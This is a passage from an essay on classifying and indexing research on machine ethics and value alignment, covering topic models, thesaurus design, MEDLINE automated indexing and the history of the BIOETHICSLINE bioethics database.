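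*Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) explains that the grouping algorithm treats points in sparse regions as noise, so it can leave some documents ungrouped. A paper halfway between machine ethics and value learning could easily lie in such a region, and dropping it would make the gap between the fields look empty.

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) avoids this problem by assigning each leftover paper to the topic that fits it best, although a paper that belongs to two topics still ends up in only one. The study set a minimum of 100 documents per topic and found 70 topics in research on language processing. With that minimum, a literature with 80 papers in the corpus could not have its own topic, however distinctive its vocabulary.

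A BERTopic model published in 2026 groups AI ethics articles in Web of Science into 16 topics, which fall into seven groups, including medical ethics, military security, news media and robotics. None of the groups is named after moral agents or value alignment. The co-citation studies of neighbouring fields had much the same result.

Researchers also use large language models to name topics and assign papers to them. They can give the model a topic's keywords and some typical titles to get a name, or a list of definitions to sort papers by, as Silva and Oduro did for their four classes. However, a neat name such as "value alignment" may make a loose collection of papers look like one field.

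*Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* used a language model in a more promising way, to extract each paper's main research question from its title and abstract. The researchers checked a random sample of 200. They wanted to know whether the questions concerned society, but the same step could reduce differences in vocabulary, since one model would phrase every question. The two imaginary abstracts about virtuous people and expert demonstrations might both become questions about how a machine can learn good behaviour from people.

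The opposite risk is that a model trained on a lot of writing about alignment might describe an article on Kantian duties as a study of value alignment. Its summaries would then make the two literatures look closer than they are. Checking only whether each summary is reasonable would probably not catch this, because each one might be reasonable by itself.

### Different ideas or different names

Two texts can be far apart on a word map because they address different questions, use different terms for the same question, or differ in style, as an informal forum post and a formal article do. Nothing in the map shows which of these reasons explains the distance.

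Closeness is ambiguous too, because one term can cover several ideas. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts that there is a consistent notion of "machine ethics". On weaker versions, a machine can "have an ethics" without reflecting or even acting, though most people would not count that as having one. Stronger versions require artificial moral agents, which may not exist yet. Two papers on "machine ethics" might therefore have little in common besides the term.

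Papers that use both vocabularies are more informative. Knoks and Slavkovik call machine ethics and value alignment "overlapping disciplines" and list both as keywords, along with reinforcement learning, so a term map would count their paper as a link between the fields. But one paper shows only that its authors see the connection. It would take many such papers, by different people, to show that the fields had begun to share a vocabulary.

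The number of topics also affects how separate two fields appear. One way to measure this is to calculate the share of papers in each topic, separately for each field, and add up the smaller of the two shares:

overlap = Σ_k min(p_k, q_k)

Here p_k is the share of machine ethics papers in topic k, and q_k is the share of value learning papers in that topic. The overlap is 100% if both fields are spread over the topics in the same way, and 0% if they have no topic in common. The table shows a hypothetical corpus with 100 papers from each field. The three-topic version splits the first topic of the two-topic version, and the five-topic version splits two of those three.

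| Number of topics | Machine ethics papers in each topic | Value learning papers in each topic | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90, 10 | 90, 10 | 100% |
| 3 | 70, 20, 10 | 10, 80, 10 | 40% |
| 5 | 50, 20, 15, 5, 10 | 2, 8, 5, 75, 10 | 30% |

Every row uses the same papers. With two topics, the first might be "agents and decisions", and the fields look identical. With three, that topic has split into moral reasoning and learned behaviour, and the fields look far apart. If finer topics only subdivide coarser ones, adding topics can never increase the overlap between fields. Software usually fits the topics afresh for each number of topics, so the overlap may sometimes rise, but it still tends to fall.

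A single overlap figure is therefore nearly meaningless. Researchers could instead report the overlap for a range of topic counts and compare it with a null model, for example by splitting the machine ethics papers at random into two halves and calculating the overlap between them. With many small topics, even random halves will not match perfectly, so only an overlap clearly lower than theirs would point to a real difference between the fields.

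That would still be a difference in words, and someone would have to read the papers to find out whether the ideas differ too.

### What close readers found

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* is a close reading of 172 papers. The researchers searched Scopus for work on value alignment and human preferences, limited the results to computer science, and later added searches on virtue ethics, the social contract and multi-agent systems. They read the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172 papers and the full text of 85. One reader labelled passages by content and grouped the labels into six themes:

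- the motives for value alignment and the approaches to it
- the challenges
- values themselves
- how people and machines reason
- how they work together
- how to design such systems

The number of themes, six, is as much a choice as the number of topics in a topic model. With only one reader, it is also unclear whether another person would have found the same themes. The main advantage over a topic model is that the reader could notice when authors used words loosely. The review found that authors treated values, goals and preferences as interchangeable. It suggests defining values as general and abstract, goals as values applied to a situation, and preferences as rankings of particular options. For the hospital program that decides whom doctors see first, fairness would be a value, treating the most urgent cases first would be a goal, and choosing one patient over another would express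 a preference. A term map would show these three words close together, but it would not show that authors were confusing them.

Computer scientists who study multi-agent systems have written a lot about norms, the shared rules that let a group of agents get along. The review counts this work as a way to align more than two agents with each other. It suggests that value alignment researchers may overlook the work because its authors don't call it value alignment, or because it doesn't use neural networks. A subject index could deal with the first problem by listing both names under one heading, but it would not make researchers more interested in work that doesn't use neural networks.

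In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked 13 questions about the idea of value in each of 94 papers. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values. Most (82%) used preferences to represent values, while 9% treated values as principles. Some form of utility maximisation, which means choosing whatever scores highest on a single numerical scale, appeared in 87%. Only 9% specified which group's values they meant.

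These figures describe one branch of alignment research. Smart and colleagues started from four well-known papers on training AI systems with human preferences or feedback and collected papers that cited them. They sorted these by citation count and kept those in which values were a central concern. Papers that build on preference training will tend to use preferences, and Smart and colleagues say the figure for utility maximisation is unsurprising because utility maximisation is part of how the training works. Asking the same questions about a sample of machine ethics papers could give very different answers.

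The percentages also vary in reliability. Smart and colleagues report that the two people who read each paper agreed around 85% of the time on average, but the 15 figures in their table average about 70%. Agreement was fairly good on the distinction between preferences and principles, at 85.5% with a kappa of 0.47. On whether a paper defined value, agreement was 75.1% and kappa was only 0.22, which is not much better than chance. The finding that most papers leave values undefined is plausible, but the exact figure of 79% is unreliable.

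The two reviews can't be compared directly on definitions. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* included only papers that tried to define value alignment and discussed its challenges, so its results don't measure how often authors define the term.

Both reviews use the term value alignment for their subject, but they seem to cover rather different literatures. The Scopus review relies heavily on work close to machine ethics, such as Allen, Smit and Wallach's 2005 paper, which supplied more passages on reasoning than any other paper. The other review covers papers that cite research on preference training. The split between machine ethics and value learning may therefore exist within the value alignment literature, and a topic model that put all of that literature in one topic would not show it.

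Surveys of machine ethics mostly use the older names. *Trends and challenges in machine ethics* (Krah and Tröschel, 2026) is an updated survey of "artificial moral agency implementations". Its title uses two names from the machine ethics tradition and neither "alignment" nor "value", so a title search for value alignment would miss it. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds a ninth name to the eight on Wallach's and Segun's lists, and defines the field as one that integrates moral philosophy into an agent's decision-making. Many value alignment researchers would recognise the aim, though probably not the emphasis on moral philosophy.

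### Shared and separate concepts

Machine ethics and value alignment share several concepts. The Scopus review found that value alignment papers discuss the same three families of ethical theory that machine ethicists have long tried to build into machines: consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; deontology, which judges them by duties and intentions; and virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. Value alignment researchers also use Allen, Smit and Wallach's distinction between top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs, mostly to argue for combining theories. Researchers in both fields commonly worry that autonomous machines will meet situations their designers did not foresee, and discuss the idea of machines learning from people.

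Utility maximisation is much less evenly shared between the two fields. It dominates Smart and colleagues' sample, and the Scopus review also found many utility-based methods, even though its papers were selected differently. Most of the deontology papers in that review were theoretical, with few working systems, whereas machine ethics has a long history of using logic and explicit rules. The two fields therefore discuss many of the same moral theories but tend to build different ones into their machines.

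There is only weak evidence that moral agency, too, is mainly a machine ethics concept. The Scopus review excluded papers on the moral status of autonomous agents from its full reading, so their absence from its six themes is not evidence of how often value alignment researchers discuss the subject. Smart and colleagues asked whether values could emerge in an AI system independently of its creators, and found a few papers suggesting that they could. These papers describe models as having "internal meta-objectives" or value systems of their own. A machine ethicist might discuss the same possibility as a question about artificial moral agents, but a search for "moral agent" or a topic model of the abstracts would probably not connect the two discussions.

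## How a controlled vocabulary joins papers that use different words

Two papers on learning good conduct from people may share no important words. A controlled vocabulary can still join them, because a person, or software trained to imitate one, assigns both the same subject term based on what they are about.

### The parts of a thesaurus

A thesaurus is a controlled vocabulary that also records how its terms are related. Inspec, a database of engineering and computing research, added the term "AI ethics" in January 2026. The term's entry in the IET's *Inspec Thesaurus* (2026) has most of the usual parts.

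| Part | Purpose | In the entry for "AI ethics" |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptor | The term that indexers assign | AI ethics |
| Entry terms | Synonyms that lead to the descriptor | AI bias, AI fairness, machine learning bias and three others |
| Broader terms | Wider subjects that include this one | artificial intelligence, computer ethics |
| Related terms | Neighbouring subjects | explainable AI, intelligent robots, philosophical aspects and 21 others |
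| Prior terms | What indexers used before 2026 | artificial intelligence, ethical aspects, social aspects of automation |

The entry for "computer ethics" links back, listing "AI ethics" as a narrower term. All six entry terms are about bias and fairness, and neither "machine ethics" nor "value alignment" is among them. The entry terms can also confuse people, because "algorithmic bias" leads to "computer ethics" but "algorithmic bias (AI)" leads to "AI ethics".

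Many thesauri also have scope notes, which define a descriptor and help indexers with borderline cases. In Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), the vocabulary of the US National Library of Medicine (NLM), the scope note for "Reinforcement Machine Learning" describes training in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards and punishments. A machine ethics project that rewarded an agent for praiseworthy acts would fit that description, though its researchers might never think to look under that descriptor.

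A concordance links one thesaurus to another. DRZE's *Bioethics Thesaurus*, for example, lists the matching terms in MeSH and three other vocabularies, so someone who knows one set of terms can search databases that use another. It also adds labels to distinguish different meanings of the same word, as in "nature [philosophy]" and "nature [ecology]". A thesaurus of machine morality would need similar labels for "agent".

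### Five draft descriptors

A small thesaurus for machine morality might start with the five descriptors below. They are only an illustration, and no organisation has adopted them.

| Descriptor | Entry terms | Scope note |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | machine morality, artificial morality, computational morality, moral machines | Building machines that make or follow moral judgements. For the conduct of people who build or use AI, use "AI ethics". |
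| Rule-based moral reasoning | top-down machine ethics, explicit ethical agents | Systems that apply stated moral rules or theories to their options. |
| Moral agency of machines | artificial moral agents, machine responsibility | Whether a machine can be a moral agent or bear responsibility. Not for papers that use "moral agent" only as a name for a system. |
| Value alignment | moral alignment, value alignment problem | Deciding which human values an AI system should act on, and getting it to do so. Not for obedience to instructions alone. |
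| Value learning | reward learning, inverse reinforcement learning, preference inference | Inferring what people want or approve of from their behaviour or feedback, whether or not it has moral content. Includes machine ethics designs in which people's praise or example trains the agent. |

The second and third descriptors are narrower terms of "Machine ethics". "Value alignment" and "Value learning" are related to it and to each other.

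A paper on a household robot that learns from its owner where to put the cups is hard to classify. It is about values if a value is anything a person wants, but not if values have to be moral. Under the moral definition, an indexer would have to judge whether each preference was a moral one, often from an abstract that mentions only demonstrations and rewards. Ng and Russell's paper would probably be excluded. The wider definition avoids this problem but includes a great many papers about preferences that have nothing to do with morality.

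The draft puts the cups paper under "Value learning" but keeps "Value learning" out of the hierarchy below "Machine ethics". Many databases let people "explode" a descriptor, which means searching for it together with all its narrower terms, so exploding "Machine ethics" would not find the cups paper. An indexer would add "Value alignment" only if the paper also covered whose wishes the robot should follow, or whether it should follow them. A paper about a robot learning when to tell a family that a patient has refused medicine would probably get both terms.

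### One paper and one query

Allen, Smit and Wallach's 2005 paper on artificial morality discusses top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs. An indexer who looked up "artificial morality" would arrive at "Machine ethics". Indexers usually choose the most specific descriptor that fits, so they would check the narrower terms and pick "Rule-based moral reasoning" for the top-down designs. The scope note for "Value learning" covers bottom-up designs that rely on people's praise, so the paper would get that descriptor too. Indexing Ng and Russell's paper takes only one step, because "inverse reinforcement learning" is an entry term for "Value learning".

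When a student types "reward learning", the search system replaces it with "Value learning" and returns both papers. A student who types "value alignment" gets neither unless they follow the link to the related term. The connection between the two papers depends on one sentence in a scope note. Without that sentence, an indexer could reasonably have put them under different descriptors, and the thesaurus would have kept them apart.

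### What a search would gain

Suppose a database contains 200 papers on getting machines to act on human values, and 80 of them use the phrase "value alignment". A search for the phrase has a recall of 80 / 200 = 0.40. Management researchers use the same phrase for the fit between employees' values and their employer's, so the search might also return 20 irrelevant papers. Its precision would then be 80 / 100 = 0.80.

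If indexers give the descriptor to 170 of the relevant papers and, by mistake, to 30 others, then:

recall = 170 / 200 = 0.85

precision = 170 / (170 + 30) = 0.85

The descriptor more than doubles recall and slightly improves precision, but the overall recall could hide a difference between the two vocabularies. If indexers assigned the descriptor to 78 of the 80 papers that use the phrase, they assigned it to only 92 of the other 120. Recall would then be 0.98 for papers that a phrase search would find anyway, but 0.77 for those it would miss. Tests of such an index should therefore report recall separately for each literature.

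Searching for either the descriptor or the phrase would find still more of the relevant papers. If indexers missed 12 of the 80 papers with the phrase, the combined search would find 182 of the 200, a recall of 0.91. Its precision would fall to about 0.78 if the two searches had no irrelevant papers in common.

Real results are less impressive than the invented example. *Integrated Care Search* (Damarell, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) tested single search terms on 213 papers about integrated care, which means joining up health services around the patient. The phrase "integrated care" found 43 of the papers (20%), and the matching MeSH heading found 95 (45%). The heading again more than doubled recall, but it still missed over half the papers.

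Subject headings can also find far fewer papers than ordinary words. *Assessment of search strategies in Medline to identify studies* tested searches against 120 relevant papers on how long COVID affects people's ability to work. A search for the two best-matching headings, one for long COVID and one for work, had a precision of 75% but found only nine of the papers. The heading "Work", combined with a set of search terms for long COVID, found 16 papers, while the plain word "work" in titles and abstracts, combined with the same terms, found 100. Nearly everyone who writes about that subject uses the word "work", so a heading could add little. Machine morality has at least nine names, so headings should help more there.

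*MeSH and text-word search strategies* (DeMars and Perruso, 2022) reports a larger test, in which subject headings found 75% of 1,521 relevant papers on the psychological and social side of type 1 diabetes in young people, and text words found 54%. But the test favoured headings, because DeMars and Perruso, when deciding which papers were relevant, removed 697 that had none of the psychosocial headings on their list. If an indexer had overlooked the psychological side of a paper, that paper could drop out of the test instead of counting as a miss for headings.

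DeMars and Perruso report precision of 47.7% for headings and 34.4% for text words, but these figures are misleading because they divided the relevant papers from each search by the results of both searches combined. Dividing by each search's own results gives roughly 64% and 60%, which are nearly the same. It is more useful to know that 692 relevant papers turned up only through headings and 372 only through text words. DeMars and Perruso recommend using both.

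### How often indexers agree

An index joins two literatures only if indexers apply its terms consistently. Mark Funk and Carolyn Reid measured consistency in 1983 for MEDLINE, the NLM's main database of medical articles, using 760 articles that indexers had accidentally processed twice. *Consistency between indexers in the LILAC database*, a later study of a Latin American and Caribbean health database, used the same approach. This approach captures indexers' ordinary work because they don't know that anyone will compare their choices.

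The usual score is Hooper's measure:

consistency = A / (A + M + N)

Here A is the number of terms both indexers chose, and M and N are the numbers of terms only one of them chose. If two indexers each choose ten terms and have seven in common, the score is 7 / (7 + 3 + 3) = 54%. This is therefore a rather harsh measure of agreement.

*12 years on* (Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman, 2017) reports that Funk and Reid found 74.7% consistency for checktags, which record basic facts such as the sex and age group of the people studied, but only 48.2% for topical headings. Consistency across all descriptors was 55.4%, somewhat above the 46.1% and 48.2% found in two smaller studies from 1968 and 1975. Indexers evidently agree more about facts than about topics, which suggests that they may index a subject as abstract as machine morality inconsistently.

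*Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs* (2026) reports finding no published figures on the internal consistency of NLM indexing. It seems to have overlooked Funk and Reid, but recent figures are scarce. It does collect error rates for single terms. Of the articles under "Overdiagnosis", a heading from 2021, 26.8% were about something else, such as misdiagnosis or overtreatment. The heading for a swollen optic nerve was wrong in 41% of the case reports examined, and the label for adaptive clinical trials was wrong 46.7% of the time. These are probably among the worst cases, since people tend to investigate terms that look suspicious. Human indexers did much better on randomised trials, missing only about 3% of them. "Value alignment" looks more like "Overdiagnosis", because it is abstract and people confuse it with several related concepts.

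### Indexing by software

NLM software began suggesting headings to human indexers in 2002, and by 2014 indexers were consulting its suggestions for 62% of articles. In December 2021, the NLM Technical Bulletin's *MEDLINE 2022 Initiative* (2021) announced a move to automated indexing, and since April 2022 software has done the first round of indexing for every MEDLINE journal. *MEDLINE Indexing Update* (Sticco, 2024) reports that the wait for headings, once one to three months, fell to one day.

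The first fully automatic system, MTIA, relied on hand-written rules and a dictionary of terms and synonyms. MTIX, which replaced it in April 2024, is a neural network trained on millions of MEDLINE records. The NLM Technical Bulletin's *MTIX* (2024) explains that the system can recognise "hip fractures" in a phrase like "hip and knee fractures", as well as some ideas that the text never states literally. In principle, a system like this could recognise that two papers address the same moral question in different words.

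The NLM scores its software by comparing it with human indexing. The score, F1, combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Hooper's measure (H) can be converted to F1 with the formula F1 = 2H / (1 + H) when both come from the same counts. For MTI, the 2014 software, Mork and colleagues report a consistency of 40.85%, which converts to 0.58 and matches the F1 they report separately. Converting Funk and Reid's results allows a rough comparison between people and software.

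| Terms compared | Two people, 1983 | MTI, 2014 | MTIA | MTIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Checktags | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Topical headings | 0.65 | 0.52 | not given | not given |

The NLM's overall figures for MTIA and MTIX also include publication types, so the columns don't match exactly. Still, MTIX seems to agree with human indexers about as well as two human indexers agreed with each other in 1983.

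This score doesn't show that MTIX indexes as well as a person. MTIX was trained to reproduce human indexing, including any habitual mistakes, and many of the indexers had already seen suggestions from older software. The score can also understate MTIX's performance. Sticco describes a review in which indexers examined MTIX's apparent errors on 185 articles and found that many were improvements or acceptable alternatives.

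Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues (2025) used a different test in *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*. Librarians read the titles and abstracts of 711 records that MTIA had indexed and wrote down the main concepts before looking at the headings. The headings covered the main concepts in 53% of records. In 43% an important concept was missing, and in about 10% a heading was too general. Some headings were wrong. A paper that shortened "chronic urticaria" to "CU" got the heading "Copper", and one on cauliflower-shaped warts got the heading for cabbages. Missing concepts do more harm, because searching for them by headings alone will not find those papers.

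These results are for MTIA, and MTIX may well do better. Amar-Zifkin and Landry (2026), in *Assessing the performance of the National Library of Medicine’s Medical Text Indexer*, describe a repeat of the study for MTIX but had no results in June 2026.

Some errors come from words with several meanings. Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025*, cite a study of 1,705 records with the heading for apple trees, 135 of which had nothing to do with the fruit. That study, *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*, traces such errors to names, metaphors, acronyms and idioms. "Agent", "value", "reward" and "alignment" all have everyday or technical meanings unrelated to morality, so software could easily make similar mistakes with them.

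The NLM planned for human curators to review about a third of automatically indexed articles. Garlock and Amar-Zifkin (2026), in *Characterizing curation*, followed 25,439 new PubMed records and found that 1,084 changed from "automated" to "curated", but the headings changed in only 23% of those. Another 110 records changed from "automated" to "human", and all of these got different headings. Together, these 1,194 records are under 5% of the sample, but this share can't be compared directly with the NLM's planned third because the sample included every new record and curation was still going on.

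Software that learns from examples, such as MTIX, can't learn to apply a new descriptor like "Value learning" until somebody has labelled a set of papers with it. Sticco says the NLM temporarily handles new headings with a simpler version of the old dictionary system, which needs a full list of synonyms and has to find those exact words in the text. It would miss a paper that expressed the idea in unfamiliar words, at least at first. A language model that works from written definitions, like the one Silva and Oduro used to classify conference papers, could start without labelled examples, though someone would still have to test it on both literatures.

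Adding descriptors may not make indexing accurate, even in an established index. In *Use of 'Pharmaceutical services' Medical Subject Headings (MeSH)*, Tonin, Gmünder and colleagues studied how articles on pharmacists' work were indexed after MeSH gained several pharmacy terms. The most common new term, "Pharmacists", appeared on only 27.8% of the articles in their main analysis and 47.7% in a second one. They concluded that the new terms had not led to accurate indexing.

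### Where current systems put machine morality

Two papers from AAAI's 2017 workshop on *AI, Ethics, and Society* are convenient for testing existing classifications. *A Value Driven Agent* comes from machine ethics and describes a robot that chooses its actions using an ethical principle drawn from example cases. *The Off-Switch Game* comes from research on value learning and argues that a robot unsure of what a person wants has a reason to let that person switch it off. Both are about machines acting well towards people, but neither title contains "moral", "ethics", "alignment" or "reward".

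The table gives each paper's nearest heading in each of seven systems. These are judgements based on the available headings, and the databases' records may differ.

| System | *A Value Driven Agent* | *The Off-Switch Game* | Together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeSH | Autonomous Robots | Autonomous Robots | Yes, among hospital and warehouse robots |
| Inspec | AI ethics | intelligent robots | No, but the terms are related |
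| ACM Computing Classification System | Philosophical foundations of AI | Inverse reinforcement learning | Only under "Computing methodologies" |
| arXiv | Artificial Intelligence | Artificial Intelligence | Yes, among most other kinds of AI research |
| PhilPapers | Machine Ethics | Artificial Intelligence Safety | Only if someone adds a second category |
| OpenAlex | Ethics and Social Impacts of AI | The same topic, or one on reinforcement learning | Possibly |
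| LessWrong | No tag unless somebody posts about it | Value Learning, if somebody posts about it | Only through posts |

The match in MeSH is mostly theoretical, because MEDLINE covers biomedical journals and no preprints, and would not normally include either paper. The National Library of Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for 2025 MeSH* lists dozens of headings, including some for particular kinds of neural network, but none for machine ethics or alignment.

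In the ACM system, authors choose terms for their own papers. The system has an exact heading for inverse reinforcement learning but none for machine ethics, so papers on value learning are easy to find, while papers on machine ethics are scattered among broader subjects. arXiv authors also choose their own categories and can list a paper in several. A philosopher might add "Computers and Society" and an engineer "Machine Learning", leaving "Artificial Intelligence" as the only category their papers share.

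The philosophy database PhilPapers is the only one of the seven with a clear place for machine ethics in its subject scheme. PhilArchive's *Machine Ethics* page, which uses the same scheme, centres the category on engineering a fully autonomous moral machine and directs other work to categories such as robot ethics and algorithmic fairness. But PhilPapers' *Robot Ethics* page includes the attempt to make robots ethical in its description of robot ethics, and names Wallach and Allen's book as a classic of that field. The scheme therefore contains the overlap between machine ethics and robot ethics that Segun complained about.

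Research on human feedback can also be filed elsewhere, as in PhilArchive's "Reinforcement learning" category, which has only three items and no editor. One item, by a large group that includes Stuart Russell, argues that social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, should guide alignment when people give conflicting feedback. The paper is about whose values a system should follow, but its category reflects the training method.

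Unlike a thesaurus, OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, has about 4,500 topics that came from grouping papers by citation. Software assigns these topics to each work. If papers on machine ethics and value learning rarely cite each other, the topics will tend to reproduce that split. LessWrong's tags are closer to a controlled vocabulary. Readers apply them to posts and vote on how relevant each one is, and many tags have a page explaining what they cover. Of the seven systems, only LessWrong's tags were designed for forum posts, but they cover a journal article only if somebody writes a post about it.

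Broad categories join the two literatures more reliably than narrow ones. The subject "AI and Ethics" on PhilSci-Archive includes Travis LaCroix's papers on moral dilemmas for machines and on value-aligned agents, along with work on political bias and predictive risk tools in criminal justice. But a category can quickly become too broad to search usefully. If all 200 relevant papers in the earlier example were in a category of 20,000, the category would have a recall of 1.00 but a precision of 0.01, and a reader would look through about 100 papers to find each relevant one.

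## Bioethics and its shared index, 1973 to 2021

Bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biological research, is the nearest precedent for a shared index of machine morality. Several professions began writing about it at once, each in its own journals. An article on when doctors may switch off a ventilator could appear in a medical, law, philosophy or theology journal, and a reader in one field had no easy way to find work from the others. Yamazaki (2001), in *問題解決型データベースBIOETHICSLINEの意義*, a Japanese article on the main bioethics database, adds that much of the debate took place in newspapers, popular magazines, statutes and general books, which medical databases mostly left out.

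The parallel is imperfect because bioethics had a wealthy funder. The National Library of Medicine (NLM) already indexed the medical side of the subject and was willing to pay someone else to index the rest.

### A library for a scattered subject

The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened at Georgetown University in 1971, with money from the Joseph P. Kennedy, Jr. Foundation. Its first director, André Hellegers, was an obstetrician who wanted ethicists, doctors, scientists and demographers to work together, according to Georgetown University Library's *The Kennedy Institute of Ethics*. The institute founded a library in 1973 and began compiling a bibliography the next year. The first volume of the annual *Bibliography of Bioethics* came out in 1975. In 1978 the NLM added the underlying database to its online system under the name BIOETHICSLINE. Yamazaki reports that it had 7,000 records then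 and grew by 1,800 to 2,000 a year.

Congress later asked the NLM to set up a national reference centre for bioethics literature, and in 1985 the Kennedy library won the competition to run it. According to the Bioethics Research Library's *About the library*, the original five-year grant was extended by three years and then became an NLM contract. The National Library of Medicine's *National Reference Center for Bioethics Literature* (1997) lists law, public policy, moral philosophy and journalism among the subjects that the centre collected and the NLM normally did not. The centre also answered questions on a free telephone line and collected course syllabuses for other teachers to use.

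By around 2000, the staff regularly checked over 100 journals, 12 databases and 30 printed indexes for literature. The databases included MEDLINE, the *Philosopher's Index*, the *Religion Index* and the *Legal Resource Index*, so the project drew on each field's own index. When the library lacked an article, staff got a copy from another Georgetown library or asked the author for a reprint. They filed about 120,000 documents this way and selected the biomedical ones for BIOETHICSLINE. Many publications were only partly about bioethics, and *Support for the BIOETHICSLINE Database* (1997), a National Library of Medicine contract notice, says that deciding which to include took skill.

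Yamazaki breaks down 3,612 records from 1998. Journal articles made up 68%, book chapters 20% and whole books 7%. The rest were newspaper articles, court decisions, laws, unpublished documents and a few recordings. MEDLINE covered only journals, so nearly a third of these records could not have appeared in it.

### A thesaurus that recorded topic and approach

The staff indexed everything with their own controlled vocabulary, the Bioethics Thesaurus. It had over 650 descriptors in 1997 and gained 25 in 1998, among them "genetic determinism", "advance care planning" and "principle-based ethics", according to the NLM Technical Bulletin's *BIOETHICSLINE Regenerated* (1998). Indexers had already used most of the new terms as "proposed descriptors". This practice, unusual in MeSH, let them try out a term on real documents before adopting it, and searches for the adopted term could also find the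 earlier records.

The thesaurus also had 15 "subject captions". Eight of them named broad areas, such as genetics and reproduction, and the other seven named an approach: analytical, clinical, empirical, legal, philosophical, popular or religious. A doctor's article and a philosopher's article on euthanasia could share a descriptor but have different captions, so readers could search for everything on the topic or only for the philosophical work.

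Over 90% of the descriptors pointed to a MeSH heading, and software used these links to add MeSH headings to BIOETHICSLINE records. Many of the links were inexact, as these examples from the 1999 edition show.

| Bioethics Thesaurus | Nearest MeSH heading |
|---|---|
| Abortion on demand | Abortion, Legal |
| Active euthanasia | Euthanasia |
| Accountability | Social Responsibility |
| Advisory committees | Public Policy |

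Anyone who searched for active euthanasia by its MeSH heading would also have found records on other kinds of euthanasia. The loss of precision is worse for advisory committees, because most work on public policy has nothing to do with them. Linking a small specialist vocabulary to a large general one makes records easier for outsiders to find but can remove the distinctions that specialists created the small one to make.

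### What MEDLINE had been missing

The NLM merged its specialist databases into its larger ones around 2000. Tybaert (2001), in *Bioethics Citations Added to PubMed*, reported that MEDLINE had gained about 22,600 journal citations that only BIOETHICSLINE had held. The NLM also revised about 26,300 records that were already in MEDLINE, adding keywords and other features from BIOETHICSLINE. The share of these journal articles that had been missing from MEDLINE was therefore

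22,600 / (22,600 + 26,300) = 46%

Before the merger, someone who searched only MEDLINE would have missed nearly half of them, however good the search terms. The gap was larger for BIOETHICSLINE as a whole. Shortly before the merger, it had about 60,000 records of all kinds, and MEDLINE held only about 26,300 of them (44%).

These figures cover only what the Kennedy staff chose to index, so they don't show how much of all bioethics writing MEDLINE had missed. They could overstate the gap, because MEDLINE may have held other relevant articles that the staff left out, and by 1997 the staff's contract also required them to index material that MEDLINE did not cover. The figures could also understate the gap, because the project aimed to cover only English-language material. Articles in other languages could have been missing from both databases without affecting the 46%.

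The merger probably most helped people who had never heard of BIOETHICSLINE. A doctor searching PubMed, the NLM's free search service, for something clinical could now come across an article from a philosophy journal. Specialists lost some convenience. PubMed could not at first search the Kennedy keywords, even though the records contained them. Records of books went to the NLM's catalogue, and people had to look elsewhere for newspaper articles and court decisions, which did not belong in an index of journal articles. One place to find them was ETHX, the Kennedy library's own catalogue.

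### About $270 a record

The best evidence on cost comes from a contract that the National Library of Medicine (NLM) awarded to the Kennedy Institute in the mid-2000s. Bioethics Today's *They Came Around...to Giving a Contract to Georgetown's Kennedy Institute* put it at $8 million. *Kennedy Ethics Institute Receives Library Grant*, in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, reported $8.1 million over five years, including $1.4 million in 2005. The NLM's *Support of the National Reference Center for Bioethics Literature Library* (2004) also announced a five-year contract, which combined two earlier ones, one for the library and one for the indexing.

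An archived directory entry from 2008, *National Reference Center for Bioethics Literature*, says that the *Bibliography of Bioethics* added about 6,000 citations a year. This gives

$8,100,000 / 5 = $1,620,000 a year

$1,620,000 / 6,000 = $270 a record

The number of records is the weakest part of this calculation. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Extension of Contract for* (2003), the institute was indexing just over 3,600 new citations a year, which would put the cost at $450 a record. Output may have grown between 2003 and 2008. But the bibliography may also have included records made by the NLM's own indexers, because BIOETHICSLINE had taken some records from MEDLINE since late 1996. If so, the Kennedy staff indexed fewer than 6,000 documents a year, and $270 a record is too low.

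Either figure is an upper bound on what the NLM paid for indexing, because the same money supported a library, a reference service and outreach. According to The Hoya, the NLM made the award largely to keep the reference centre running. If indexing took a third of the budget, it cost $90 a record at the higher output and $150 at the lower. The true share is unknown, and the NLM's notices about the two earlier contracts don't give separate prices. To index a document, staff had to find it, judge whether it was relevant, obtain it, choose descriptors and keep a paper copy for interlibrary loans.

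The index could still have cost more than the NLM paid. Bioethics Today wrote that the NLM had "finally agreed to carry their weight", which suggests that the institute had been paying for some of the work itself. If it continued to do so, the contract shows only the main funder's share of the cost and leaves out Georgetown's.

### The end of the contract

The NLM negotiated these contracts only with the Kennedy Institute. It argued in successive notices that no other organisation could do the job, because the institute had the collection and experienced staff and owned the rights to the BIOETHICSLINE data from 1974 to 1987. Using one supplier avoided duplicate work but made the index dependent on a single institute with one main funder.

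NLM funding ended in 2009, although Bioethics Today had expected the new contract to secure the centre's free telephone line for at least another decade. The *Bibliography of bioethics* (1975) stopped the same year, with its 35th volume. In 2010 the centre became the Bioethics Research Library, which still has more than 31,000 books.

The NLM and the Kennedy Institute designed PubMed's bioethics filter, a long stored search that combined MeSH headings, title words and the names of bioethics journals. The NLM last modified it in February 2019. The NLM Technical Bulletin's *Updates on PubMed and NLM Catalog Filters and Subsets* (2021) announced in October that the filter would disappear that December, along with 14 others, including those for AIDS and cancer.

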